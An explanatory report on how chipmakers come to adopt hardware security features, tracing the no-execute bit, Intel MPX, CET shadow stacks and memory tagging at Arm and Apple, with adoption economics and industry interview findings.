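# How safety-relevant hardware features come to be adopted by chip manufacturers

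## How a new feature gets into a chip, and why many do not

Safety-relevant hardware features are functions of a computer chip that make the system around it harder to attack, easier to check or harder to misuse. Some sit in the main processor, some in memory chips, and some in a small separate chip on the circuit board. The ideas often come from people who do not design commercial chips, such as university researchers, security engineers, government agencies and, for AI chips, policy institutes. Chipmakers, meaning companies that design processors or memory for sale whether or not they own the factories, decide which features to include. They have adopted some of these ideas, often a decade or more after the first proposal, but have not adopted many others.

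Protection features stop a program from doing damage while it runs. Most of them serve memory safety, which means that a program uses only the memory it is entitled to use, and only while it is entitled to use it. Programs written in the older languages C and C++ are often not memory-safe. An attacker who sends such a program more data than it has reserved room for can overwrite neighbouring memory and sometimes take control of the machine. One defence is memory tagging, in which the processor keeps a small label on each block of memory and on each pointer (the stored address the program uses to reach the block), compares the two labels at every access and raises an error if they differ.

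Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its own identity, state or software, which another machine can check remotely. It starts from a root of trust, which Adam Hastings and Simha Sethumadhavan, computer architects at Columbia University, define on the blog *Computer Architecture Today* as a small, trusted set of hardware that can verify its own integrity and then that of other components. For example, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most modern PCs, records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts and signs the record on request.

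Limits on use restrict what a chip's owner can do with it. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, and several current proposals would have AI chips prove roughly where in the world they are. A chipmaker can hardly sell such a limit as an improvement, because it takes something away from the buyer for the sake of third parties. Protection features, by contrast, help the buyer, even one who never notices them, and attestation helps a bank or a cloud customer who needs assurance about a distant machine.

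### From definition to working software

The chipmaker's architects first define what a new feature will do and whether it changes the instruction set, the list of operations a processor offers to software. Engineers then turn the definition into circuits, which have to share the chip with everything else. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described that competition in *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a market study for CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge that enforces memory safety in hardware. On a phone chip, a security circuit competes with battery life, image processing, gaming performance and AI processing, all of which customers already ask for. DSIT estimated that developing, optimising and testing a phone-class processor takes 200 to 300 engineer-years, "or hundreds of millions of dollars of investment". Three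 hundred engineer-years at $300,000 each come to only $90 million, so the larger figure must include large costs besides salaries.

Engineers next verify the design by simulating it and testing it against its definition before anyone manufactures it. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first chips back from the factory needed no redesign, down from 14.4% in 2024. The study's *Executive Findings*, which reported 604 participants, put verification at roughly half of project time and found most projects behind schedule. Siemens has an interest in making verification look hard, but the direction of the numbers helps explain why project managers are wary of optional features, since each one adds verification work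 and a late addition can delay the whole chip.

Tape-out is when the chipmaker fixes the design and sends it for manufacture. A change after that means another round of manufacturing. DSIT found that factories build the designs they receive and make no design decisions, so an advocate for a new feature gains little by lobbying them.

Software work remains after the chip is finished. If the feature changes the instruction set, engineers must update compilers (the programs that translate source code into processor instructions) to use it and operating systems to manage it. Application developers may have to recompile their programs, and sometimes rewrite parts of them. DSIT estimated that moving a phone's software to CHERI would take a company the size of Google or Apple many thousands of engineering hours, if not millions.

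The people DSIT interviewed expected a technology of this kind to take five or six years to reach phones and five to eight to reach cars. For defence equipment, writing the requirement takes about two years and building to it takes another two or three. Simple connected consumer devices might take only two or three years. These are guesses about one technology that requires extensive software changes, so a feature that works without such changes should be adopted faster.

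They also leave out the years of research beforehand. *A Survey of Hardware Improvements to Secure Program Execution* (Zhao, Shuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a usual path in which a defence starts as pure software, academics propose hardware to speed it up, and manufacturers eventually build a version. For attacks that overflow a program's memory, the survey starts with two software checks, RAD in 2001 and SoftBound in 2009. Academic hardware proposals followed in 2013 and 2015, then Intel's bounds-checking extension around 2015 and its control-flow protection around 2020. That is 14 to 19 years from the first step to a product. This sequence suggests that the research led to the products, but does not establish it. An academic design published in 2015 is unlikely to have prompted a chip that Intel was already selling. And because the list starts from commercial features and works backwards,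 it does not show how many proposals were never adopted.

Some features avoid part of this path because they need no new silicon. Firmware is software stored in a device that runs below the operating system, and the manufacturer can often update it after sale. A firmware feature can reach chips that customers already own, while a new circuit has to wait for the next design. However, a circuit is faster, and a remote attacker cannot easily alter it. Zhao and colleagues compare SoftBound, which slowed programs by 71%, with a hardware counterpart that slowed them by 5 to 9%. Mistakes in hardware are also harder to fix. *Regulation, Policy and Cybersecurity* (Benson, Furnell and colleagues, 2021) repeats Levine's 2021 warning about the design and production of integrated circuits, which is that owners can patch flawed software but must replace flawed hardware.

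### The deadlock between hardware and software

Even a cheap and well-tested feature can fail if no software supports it. DSIT gives three reasons why the market had not solved hardware security problems that date back to the 1970s. Manufacturers will not make hardware that has no software, developers will not write software for hardware that does not exist, and consumers, largely unaware of the risks, do not ask for either.

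A small example shows how the first two reasons reinforce each other. Suppose a chipmaker and a software maker each pay 2 to support a feature, and each gains 5 only if both support it. The chipmaker's result comes first in each cell.

| | Software maker supports it | Software maker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker supports it | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| Chipmaker does not | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither company can do better by changing its decision alone. If both support the feature, a company that drops out goes from 3 to 0. If neither does, a company that goes first falls from 0 to −2. Both would prefer the first outcome, yet they can remain in the second indefinitely. Supporting the feature is worthwhile for a company only if it expects the other to follow with a probability p above 40%, because the expected payoff, 3p − 2(1 − p), is positive only when p is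 greater than 0.4.

A grant of 1 to the chipmaker halves its cost and lowers the chance of software support that would justify building the feature to 20%. A grant slightly above 2 makes the feature worth building whatever the software maker does. The software maker, now sure of the hardware, follows without a grant because it earns 3 by doing so and 0 otherwise. A large buyer can achieve the same result by paying the chipmaker an extra 3 for chips with the feature, whether or not the software is ready, because the chipmaker then earns 1 even without the software. A requirement with a penalty of 3 for leaving the feature out also works, because the chipmaker would rather lose 2 by building it than 3 by refusing. Once both companies have adopted the feature, the grant or penalty can end and neither has a reason to go back.

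A company that controls both sides needs less of a push, since it pays 4 and gains 10. DSIT therefore expects adoption to be simpler for firms such as Apple, Google and Samsung, though it warns that divisions of the same company can also fail to coordinate.

The third reason, that buyers do not ask for the feature, is a bigger obstacle than the example has shown so far. The gain of 5 depends on someone being willing to pay for the feature. If the gain shrinks to 1, both companies lose 1 by cooperating, and the only stable outcome is for both to leave the feature out. A temporary grant would then maintain support for the feature only until the money runs out.

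### Buyers who cannot tell

*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2020) explains weak demand with the "market for lemons", an argument George Akerlof first made about used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so buyers offer a middling price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and the price falls with it.

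The same argument might apply to chips. Suppose an ordinary chip costs 100 to make and is worth 105 to its buyer, while a more secure one costs 120 and is worth 130. Buyers who cannot tell them apart, and who expect half the chips to be of each kind, will pay 117.5, the average of the two values. The maker of the secure chip loses 2.5 on every sale and drops it, and the price settles at 105. If buyers could tell the chips apart, they would pay enough for the secure one to leave both them and its maker better off.

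Buyers can measure a chip's speed even when they cannot measure its security. Hastings and Sethumadhavan argue that this puts rival chipmakers in a prisoner's dilemma. All would benefit if everyone accepted a slightly slower, safer design, but each does better by leaving the defence out and winning on performance. In the deadlock between hardware and software, a company wants to cooperate once it knows its partner will. Rival chipmakers are still tempted to defect after the others have agreed, so a one-off push is not enough. Hastings and Sethumadhavan therefore want a standing authority, which could be a government or an industry body. They allow that publicity can sometimes be enough, as with the Meltdown flaw of 2018, which affected Intel but not its main rival, AMD.

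Their case rests on reasoning and three case studies, without data on what buyers would pay. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) offers some evidence of this. It repeats the lemons argument and adds that hardware companies accept security features only when the slowdown is "razor-thin". But its measurements of user satisfaction suggest that people may tolerate more slowdown than the industry assumes. The experiments covered personal devices but not server buyers, who know more about what they are getting.

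The history of processors is reasonably consistent with the idea that demand drives the adoption of security features. In *Computer Architecture Today*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan describe strong interest in security during the 1970s and early 1980s, then a lull through the late 1980s and 1990s, when chipmakers competed on clock speed and moved towards simpler instruction sets. They suggest that vendors expected performance to make up for everything else, and that mass attacks were still rare while personal computing and the internet were young. Because instruction sets last for decades, later machines inherited the choices of that period. The lull also left a shortage of people trained in security.

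Support did return, but the two authors think it mostly served corporate interests: copy protection for games and films, and virtualization, which lets a cloud company run many customers' systems on one machine. They raise the possibility, without testing it, that large corporate buyers shape processor designs far more than ordinary people do. DSIT's account of the supply chain is consistent with this. It found that chip designers choose the security features themselves unless the companies ordering the chips specify them.

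### What people in the industry report

For *Drivers and barriers for secure hardware adoption across ecosystem stakeholders*, Tomlinson, Parkin and Shaikh (2022) held 23 interviews with 25 senior managers and technical staff between April and July 2021. Two trade associations helped recruit them. Eleven worked in design and manufacturing, four in systems integration, and six in consulting, evaluation and certification, while four represented end users. Most of the participants were in the UK. The interviews followed about a dozen core questions and usually lasted an hour. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme.

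Every participant named compliance, standards or regulation as a driver, and some thought little else mattered. One said you could almost trace sales of hardware security modules, which guard cryptographic keys, from the dates of new rules. Another said that if a public body required a TPM in its next laptops, manufacturers would include one. Others named reputation, protection of revenue and trade secrets, and the shock of published attacks on cars in 2014 and 2015 as drivers. One participant, however, found current regulations too general to favour hardware over software.

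The main barriers were cost, complexity and lack of expertise. The benefits were hard to express in money, because nobody had good records of what breaches cost or of which ones hardware would have prevented. Small orders were another obstacle. A participant with military experience recalled an order that seemed big to the buyer but was tiny compared with orders for mobile phones. Another participant remembered when Arm's protected-execution technology was available only to customers who used millions of chips. Participants disagreed about whether hardware costs more than software. Several assumed that it does, but one from the car industry judged hardware cheaper, even after noting that 10 cents on each of about 100 control units adds up (to about $10 a car).

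Tomlinson and colleagues found "no dominant chain of decision making". Boards press for better security, technical staff judge the options, product owners fear being blamed for a breach, and procurement staff may look only at the price. An outsider with a good design therefore has to persuade several people, each with a different argument.

The sample is small, and many participants talked about what other companies ought to do. The study also covers firms that buy or integrate secure hardware more than it covers how processor designers decide to accept a new circuit. The UK programme that backed CHERI also funded the study. Still, the participants' agreement on compliance is striking, because some of them sell secure hardware and might have been expected to credit their products' merits.

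### The routes open to outsiders

People who do not design commercial chips can reach those who do by four main routes. One is targeted research on a problem the chipmaker already has, done within its limits on chip area, power and compatibility. Such research can lower the cost of a feature, and high cost often keeps publishable ideas from being used.

Demonstrations change what people believe. An attack, such as the car attacks that Tomlinson's participants remembered, shows buyers a danger they had not been able to see. A working prototype shows that the defence runs real software at a tolerable speed.

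In a commercial venture, the outsiders start or join a company and sell the feature themselves, as a chip or as a design that others license. They don't need a large chipmaker's permission, but they take on the costs it would otherwise have paid and must find customers before their money runs out.

Standards bring many companies to the same decision at once. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, has no legal power, but Hastings and Sethumadhavan point out that a memory maker who ignored its standards would find few customers, since buyers want interchangeable parts. A software standard can have the same effect when it requires or rewards a hardware feature. Benson and colleagues cite Microsoft's decision to require a TPM for Windows 11, which gave PC makers a reason to include one even if their customers had not heard of it. The process is still developing. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation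 Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026) reports on a workshop on the subject for the US standards agency NIST.

Law is a fifth force. Outsiders can influence it by supplying evidence, drafting technical language or developing a standard that a legislature later adopts, but they cannot pass it themselves. DSIT gives the example of connected consumer devices, for which a voluntary UK code of practice became the basis of a European standard, ETSI EN 303 645. Parts of that standard became mandatory in the UK on 29 April 2024.

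## Three Intel and AMD defences: no-execute memory, bounds checking and shadow stacks

Intel and AMD processors share an instruction set, x86, which most PCs and servers use. Three x86 defences against attacks on memory-unsafe programs have been adopted to very different degrees. The no-execute bit, introduced in 2003, became a requirement for running Windows. Intel's bounds-checking extension, MPX, lost its software support within five years of the first chips that had it. Shadow stacks, which protect the addresses a program uses to return from one routine to another, have shipped since 2020, but software makers have only partly adopted them.

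### One bit per page

In the simplest buffer-overflow attack, the attacker writes a small program into the victim's memory and gets the processor to run it. This worked on x86 machines because they did not keep code and data apart. According to the computing-history blog OS/2 Museum, chips from the 80286 onwards could label large segments of memory as code or data. Later operating systems, however, used overlapping segments that each covered the whole memory, so the labels no longer separated the two and a program could run any data it could read.

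No-execute protection works on pages, the small fixed-size blocks in which an operating system hands out memory. The operating system keeps a table with an entry for each page, recording where the page is and whether the program may write to it. No-execute protection adds one bit to each entry. If the bit is set, the processor raises an error when a program tries to run instructions from that page. The operating system sets this bit for the stack and the heap, where programs keep their working data, so code injected there will not run.

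Even without new hardware, programmers had already found a way to stop programs from running data as code. The PaX project, a set of security patches for Linux, began around 2000, according to a message quoted in *simple PaX memory protection benchmark* (Venda, 2005). Because x86 pages had no execute permission that PaX could remove, PaX marked data pages as reserved for the operating system. The program's first attempt to access such a page then handed control to the kernel, the operating system's core. PaX compared the address the program was trying to access with the address of its current instruction. If the two matched, the program was trying to run data, and PaX ended it. Otherwise the program was only reading or writing, so PaX briefly removed the mark and made the processor look up the page. The processor stored the result in a small cache for data addresses, separate from its cache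 for instruction addresses, and PaX restored the mark. Later reads and writes used the cached result, while attempts to run the page still failed.

This took time because the kernel had to intervene again whenever a page's entry dropped out of the cache. A hardware no-execute bit makes that intervention unnecessary.

AMD included the bit in AMD64, its 64-bit extension of x86. Tom's Hardware's *Looking ahead to Intel's 925XE chipset and FSB1066* dates the first chips to April 2003, when AMD launched the Opteron for servers, with the Athlon 64 for PCs following in September. It is unclear whether AMD took the idea from PaX, since several other processor families, including Intel's Itanium, already had an equivalent. AMD was well placed to add the bit because AMD64 used 64-bit table entries, which had room for it, while the older 32-bit entries did not. AMD assigned the topmost bit to no-execute.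 The bit is zero unless software sets it, and zero means that code in the page can run, so operating systems without support for the feature worked as before.

The low cost made the deadlock between hardware and software much less of a problem. In the earlier example, if the cost fell from 2 to 0.1, the chipmaker would need only a 2% chance of software support to justify building the feature, instead of 40%.

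AMD went first. In *Chips to fight viruses* (January 2004), Kanellos reported that Athlon 64 chips already contained the circuitry, but that users could not activate it until Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Microsoft had publicly committed itself by then. In a blog post of 4 November 2003, *Just follow the rules and nobody gets hurt*, a Microsoft developer told programmers that the stack and heap would stop being executable on processors that supported this. In an announcement quoted in The Register's *MS to intro hardware-linked security for AMD64, Itanium, future CPUs*, Microsoft said that it expected future processors to have the feature and was "encouraging this trend".

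The feature was also easy to market. Kanellos cites an analysis by AMD and Microsoft which found that the feature might have made about half of the previous two years' Windows security updates unnecessary, though both companies had an interest in a high figure. In February, AMD (2004) promoted the bit as "enhanced virus protection", which buyers could understand more easily than a change to page tables.

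Intel followed within about a year and a half. Its president, Paul Otellini, told analysts in spring 2004 that Prescott, the newest Pentium 4 design, supported the feature and closed "one of the most abused holes" in Windows (CRN, *Intel's Prescott To Close Off Widely Used Hacker Route*). Prescott chips were already on sale, but the feature required a minor revision of the design. The Register (2004) expected the feature in Xeon server chips in late September and in the Pentium 4 in the last quarter of the year. Intel had little choice on its 64-bit chips, because it was making them compatible with AMD's, but OS/2 Museum notes that it also added the bit to some 32-bit chips. The blog presumes that Microsoft had asked for this, and Microsoft's documentation of the service pack (Andersen and Abella, 2004, *Part 3*) does describe continuing work with processor vendors to encourage adoption.

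Intel also helped bring no-execute support to Linux. *NX (No eXecute) support for x86*, Molnar's 2004 patch that brought the feature to 32-bit Linux, credits two Intel engineers with the prototype and says that the smaller x86 makers Transmeta and VIA had also announced support.

Most programs needed no changes, but those that generate code while they run, as many language interpreters do, had to explicitly request memory that could hold executable code. 32-bit Windows had to switch to the wider table entries to use the bit. Andersen and Abella report that some device drivers could not handle those entries and some test machines failed to start. Microsoft worked around the driver problems inside Windows. As a precaution, the default setting at first protected only Windows' own system programs and applications that opted in.

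PC makers were another obstacle. Intel had added a switch that disables no-execute memory, and according to OS/2 Museum, some manufacturers shipped machines with the feature disabled. Some laptops gave owners no way to turn it on. Microsoft and the Linux developers responded by overriding the switch, and Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 require the feature.

### Intel MPX and the cost of checking every pointer

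No-execute memory stops injected code from running but does not prevent buffer overflows. Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) was designed to prevent them by checking each pointer against the bounds of the object it was meant to point to. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii et al., 2017) describes how MPX worked and measures its overhead.

MPX added seven instructions and four registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. Each register held the lowest and highest address that a pointer was allowed to use. If a program reserves an array of ten 8-byte items starting at address *a*, the compiler inserts an instruction that records the bounds *a* and *a* + 79. Before every access, it inserts two more instructions, one to check the address against the lower bound and one for the upper. An eleventh item would start at *a* + 80, so an attempt to read it fails the upper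 check and the processor raises an error.

Real programs have far more than four pointers in use, so most bounds had to go into tables in ordinary memory. The processor looked up a pointer's bounds using the address where the pointer was stored. One part of the address selected a directory entry, which pointed to a table, and another part selected the row in that table. Each lookup needed about three register moves, three shifts and two memory reads. Oleksenko and colleagues measured 4 to 6 cycles for an instruction that loaded or stored bounds, compared with one cycle for a simple check.

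They ran 38 programs from three standard benchmark collections, ten times each, on a four-core Intel server processor. They compiled the programs with MPX using both GCC, the free compiler that most Linux developers use, and Intel's own compiler. They compared MPX with three software-only tools. AddressSanitizer surrounds each object with forbidden zones and checks accesses against a map of them. SAFECode checks that a pointer stays within a group of related objects, and SoftBound keeps separate bounds for every pointer, much like MPX. AddressSanitizer is the most useful comparison because SAFECode and SoftBound were research prototypes that could not run many of the larger programs.

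With full checking, programs took about 1.5 times as long under Intel's compiler and 2.5 times as long under GCC. AddressSanitizer, which needs no special hardware, performed about as well as MPX under Intel's compiler and better than MPX under GCC. One reason for MPX's slowdown was that most bounds checks needed the same processor unit, so they had to run one after another. The researchers thought a chip with more such units might bring the slowdown below 20%, roughly the most users accept in practice, but said they had no hard proof. Checking only writes cut the slowdown to between 18 and 30%, but missed attacks that steal data by reading out of bounds.

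MPX used less memory than AddressSanitizer on the benchmarks, about twice the normal amount against 2.8 times. Results for real server software varied more:

| Memory used at peak load (MB) | Unprotected | MPX | AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 9.4 | 120 | 33 |
| Nginx web server | 4.3 | 18 | 380 |
| Memcached data cache | 73 | 352 | 95 |

Apache and Nginx handled at least 86% of their normal traffic under MPX, partly because the network was the bottleneck. Memcached handled only about half.

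The security results were mixed. The researchers used a test program that attacks itself. When they compiled it using GCC without protection, 64 attacks worked. With GCC's default MPX settings, 41 still worked, because of a bug in a supporting library and a lenient default. After the researchers changed two settings, none worked, whereas AddressSanitizer let 12 through. MPX could catch an overflow from one field of an object into the next, which AddressSanitizer generally cannot. MPX also found six real errors in the benchmark programs, one of them previously unreported.

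But MPX missed a known flaw in Nginx that AddressSanitizer caught, because the overflow happened inside a standard library function that the MPX software did not cover. MPX also did not stop programs from using memory after releasing it. In programs with several threads, it could raise false alarms and miss real errors. The processor loaded a pointer and its bounds in separate steps, and if another thread changed both in between, it checked the old pointer against the new bounds. The researchers wrote a small program that produced both kinds of error, though they did not see either in the benchmarks.

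With full checking, MPX broke 5 of the 38 programs under GCC and 8 under Intel's compiler, while AddressSanitizer broke none. Many of the failures came from common C habits that MPX treated as attacks, such as declaring an array with one element and then using it as a longer one. Developers could relax the rules, but then they lost protection within objects, which was MPX's main advantage.

MPX failed even though Linux and GCC supported it before the first chips came out. *Module 5*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides (Xu, 2023), reports that Intel described MPX in July 2013, Linux supported it in February 2015 and GCC in April 2015. The first chips came out that August. To use MPX, however, developers had to rebuild their programs and libraries, fix whatever broke, and accept a slowdown close to that of a tool that already worked on any processor.

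GCC dropped MPX in May 2019. Linux removed its support in March 2020, when the kernel code was of little use because GCC, the main Linux compiler, could no longer build programs that used MPX. According to Xu, Intel also removed MPX from its instruction-set manual in 2019. These withdrawals are consistent with what Oleksenko and colleagues had found, but the timing does not show that their study caused them. Chipmakers later addressed the same problem with memory tagging, which compares short labels instead of checking exact bounds.

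### Shadow stacks and marked entry points

Once attackers could no longer run their own code, they had reason to reuse code that was already there. PaX's designers had anticipated this. They distinguished between attacks that introduce new code, attacks that run existing code in the wrong order, and attacks that run it in the right order on false data. No-execute memory deals only with the first kind, and they planned a separate defence against the second.

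The usual way to do that is to overwrite return addresses. When a program calls a routine, it stores on the stack the address to return to afterwards. An attacker who replaces that address can send the program to a fragment of existing code that ends in another return, then to another fragment, and so on. A long enough chain of fragments can do almost anything without any injected instructions. Security researchers call this return-oriented programming.

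Academic researchers responded with control-flow integrity, which checks while a program runs that each jump goes somewhere the program's design allows. Xu traces a version of the idea to a 2002 paper on "program shepherding". Martín Abadi, Mihai Budiu, Úlfar Erlingsson and Jay Ligatti gave it its present name in 2005 and enforced it by adding checks to compiled programs. Microsoft later tried a software version for return addresses, Return Flow Guard, which kept a second copy of each address in a hidden part of memory. Xu notes that an attack could find this memory by measuring side effects in the processor. That gave Microsoft a good reason to want the hardware to protect the copy.

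Intel published a specification for Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) in 2016. Intel's *Defensive Research* lists CET among the technologies to which the company's researchers contributed. The general idea came from academic work, but Intel's engineers had to turn it into a processor feature, and the first products arrived four years after the specification.

The shadow stack, one of CET's two parts, is a second stack that holds only return addresses, in memory that ordinary write instructions cannot change. Each time the program calls a routine, the processor puts the return address on both stacks. When the routine finishes, the processor compares the two copies. If an attacker has altered the one on the ordinary stack, the copies differ and the processor raises an error.

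Indirect-branch tracking covers jumps and calls whose destination the program works out while running. The compiler puts a marker instruction at each place where such a jump or call may land, and the processor raises an error if one lands anywhere else. The check is loose because the processor tests only whether a marker is there. In an example of Xu's, a program calls two functions, *foo* and *bar*, through separate pointers, so both carry markers. An attacker who makes the first pointer lead to *bar* still passes the check. A stricter software check could also require the function to be of the expected type.

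Intel's first chips with CET went on sale in September 2020. AMD's Zen 3 processors followed in November with shadow stacks but without branch tracking. Microsoft had described its plans for shadow stacks in Windows that March, before either product. Linux was slower and supported them for applications only in 2023. Mhassni (2026), in *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, an Intel article from July, lists what each system supported by then:

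| | Shadow stack | Indirect-branch tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | No | Yes |
| Linux applications | Yes | No |
| Windows kernel | Yes | No, uses a software check |
| Windows applications | Yes | No, uses a software check |

None of the four rows has both halves of CET. Even on systems that support shadow stacks, a program may not use them, because developers generally have to build it for them first. Mhassni gives no figures for how many machines or programs have the protection switched on. As of 2026, CET is widely available on new processors and in current operating systems, but its coverage is incomplete and the extent of that coverage is uncertain.

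Some evidence suggests that CET works when it is turned on. Mhassni reports a test on the operating system FreeBSD, in which Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw. The security firm Calif had used another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, to write an attack that took full control of a machine remotely. Intel used its own experimental patches to add CET support to a vulnerable FreeBSD kernel, then ran the attack twice. It succeeded with CET off and failed with CET on. The test covered only one attack and was run by the company that sells the defence.

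Intel's *2026 Platform Security Report* quotes Andrea Allievi, a Windows developer at Microsoft, as saying that attackers of the Windows kernel turned to corrupting data or page tables after CET. If so, they moved to the remaining method on PaX's list, which is to run existing code in the right order on false data. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center found a way around CET that exploits how Linux handles program crashes, and worked with the kernel's developers on patches.

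### What separated them

Early commitment from an operating-system maker does not explain the different outcomes. Linux supported MPX six months before the first MPX chips appeared, while AMD sold chips with the no-execute bit for more than a year before a Windows XP service pack put the feature to general use.

Speed and the work required of developers explain more about adoption. The no-execute bit has no measurable effect on speed, and Microsoft could turn it on for Windows' own programs without waiting for other developers. MPX slowed programs by half or more and protected only those that developers had rebuilt. CET falls between the two. Its shadow-stack check is part of call and return instructions that the processor runs anyway, so the slowdown should be small, but developers still have to rebuild their programs and operating systems have to manage a second stack for each thread.

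## Memory tagging at Arm, Apple, Intel and AMD

Memory tagging is less precise than Intel's MPX but has much lower overhead. Oracle began selling server processors with a form of tagging in 2015. Arm, the British company whose instruction set nearly all phones use, specified its own version in 2019, and Apple turned on an improved version in every iPhone 17 in September 2025. Intel and AMD have announced a joint version but no product that includes it.

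### How the tags work

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) divides memory into blocks of 16 bytes. *Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in AArch64 Linux* (Frascino and Marinas, 2020) explains that each block has a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, and that each pointer carries its own tag in bits 56 to 59. The pointer has room for the tag because Arm processors can ignore the top eight bits of a 64-bit address when they look up memory.

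Suppose a program asks for 32 bytes. The allocator, the software that hands out memory, picks a tag, say 5, sets it on two neighbouring blocks and puts it into the pointer it returns. At every read or write through that pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag. If the program runs past the end of its 32 bytes into an object with tag 9, the tags differ and the processor raises an error. When the program releases the memory, the allocator can change the blocks' tag to 12. The processor then also raises an error if the program uses an old pointer that still carries 5, a mistake known as use-after-free.

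Each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, so the tags take up 3.125% of the memory they cover. Tagging all the memory on an 8 GB phone would use 256 MB. The processor also needs time and circuitry to fetch and compare the tags.

A pointer with a random wrong tag passes the check 1 time in 16. The allocator can ensure that simple overflows are caught by always giving neighbouring objects different tags, but it cannot do the same for every stale pointer or every jump to a distant object. An attack that needs two independent lucky guesses works 1 time in 256. However, an attacker who needs only one, and can try again after each crash against fresh random tags, has about a 51% chance of success within 11 attempts (1 − (15/16)^11). Tagging therefore works best if the system limits retries and records crashes. It also depends on keeping the tags secret, since an attacker who can find out the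 tag does not have to guess.

Tagging cannot detect an overflow from one field of an object into the next, because the whole object has the same tag. CHERI, the Cambridge design, replaces guessable tags with exact limits on each pointer, but it requires more changes to both hardware and software.

MTE can report errors synchronously or asynchronously. In synchronous mode, the processor stops the program at the faulty instruction, before the instruction takes effect. In asynchronous mode, the processor records the tag mismatch and continues, and the operating system ends the program slightly later, typically when the kernel next takes control. Asynchronous mode is faster because the processor can finish a write without waiting for the tag check. A developer looking for bugs loses little except the exact location of the error. The delay matters much more for security, because the forbidden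 write has already happened and an attacker may be able to use it before the program ends.

### From Oracle's servers to Google's phones

Oracle's 2015 SPARC M7 processor used one 4-bit tag for every 64 bytes. This took 0.78% extra memory, a quarter of Arm's overhead, but the allocator had to round small objects up to 64 bytes, so a 20-byte object wasted 44 bytes, compared with 12 on Arm. Oracle made both the processor and the Solaris operating system, so it did not have to wait for another company's software. But few customers used SPARC, and Oracle largely stopped developing it in 2017.

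Google's problem was more widespread because Android and the Chrome browser contain a lot of C and C++. Its engineers had already built the software checker AddressSanitizer, but it was too slow to leave on in most finished products. In 2018, a group led by Kostya Serebryany compared SPARC's tags with a software version of tagging for existing Arm chips and argued for wider hardware support. Google worked with Arm on the design of MTE and announced in 2019 that Android would support it. This made it less risky for Arm to go first, because the main maker of phone software outside Apple had committed to MTE before the chips existed.

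Arm's memory tagging feature, MTE, took about four years to reach phone users. Arm licenses designs and does not sell phone chips, so several companies had to act in turn. Arm had to add tagging to its processor cores, a chip company had to build a chip around those cores, and a phone maker had to reserve memory for the tags and enable the feature. In February 2023, Arm reported that Google had adopted MTE in Android and that the Chinese phone maker Honor was making it available to developers (Arm, 2023). Google released the Pixel 8 that October with MTE as an option for developers.

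GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixel phones, went further and used tagging as an everyday defence. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025) notes that it did so before Apple. Google offered MTE to people who joined its programme for users at high risk of attack, and left it off for most others. One likely reason is that tagging turns hidden bugs into visible crashes. An app that has been reading memory after releasing it, without apparent harm for years, stops working, and its users may blame the phone.

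The AmpereOne line of Arm-based server processors also supports memory tagging. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (2025) argues that memory safety remains a problem on servers because the move to safer languages such as Rust has been slower than desired.

### Apple's stronger version

Apple wanted a defence against mercenary spyware, which companies sell mainly to governments and which can cost millions of dollars to develop. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the September 2025 post that introduced its version of tagging, reports that the known spyware attacks on iPhones all relied on memory-safety flaws. Apple had added pointer authentication to its chips in 2018. This hardware defence cryptographically signs certain pointers so that an attacker cannot easily replace them. Its success persuaded Apple's engineers to look for a hardware defence against memory errors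 themselves.

Apple found MTE too weak to stop attacks on phones in use. It rejected asynchronous checking because a program can keep running for a time after a bad memory access. It also objected that the original MTE did not check access to untagged memory, such as the global variables in which programs keep settings. An attacker could use an overflow in tagged memory to reach those variables and change how a program behaved. Apple worked with Arm on a revised specification, Enhanced MTE, which Arm released in 2022. It requires code that reaches from a tagged region into untagged memory to know the region's tag.

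Apple had more influence over Arm than a university group would have had, because it designs its own processors and could build whatever the two companies agreed on.

Even the enhanced version depends on attackers not learning the tags. Processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early, and the timing of this work can reveal secrets. Two research attacks, StickyTags and TikTag, used such effects to defeat MTE on Pixel phones, in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Apple designed its chips so that tag values do not affect this early work. It also made tags harder to predict and added protection for the memory where the system stores them.

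Checking every access synchronously would have been slow, so Apple reduced the number of checks. Its allocators already sorted objects by type and kept different types on separate 16 KB pages, which made it harder for an attacker to use one type of object to corrupt another. This did not help with small objects of the same type on the same page, so Apple used tags mainly for those. Its engineers then estimated how many tag checks the operating system would need and designed the chip to handle them. The allocators also protect older iPhones that lack tagging hardware.

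Apple calls the combination Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). It is on by default in all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, where it protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Other companies can choose to turn it on for their own apps. Apple's security guide also lists it for the M5, the chip in newer Macs. Apple says it devoted more chip area, processor speed and memory to security than ever before, but gives no figures for these or for the slowdown.

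Apple's attack researchers worked on the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. They tried to rebuild real exploit chains (sequences of flaws that together give an attacker control of a device) for protected systems. Because those chains dated from before MIE, the researchers also picked the recent flaws they expected to be most likely to survive it, and listed every way to exploit them. They could not make any of the chains work, even after swapping in new flaws. Apple's chart of six real chains shows that the allocators, the tags or both would have interrupted each one, often at an early step.

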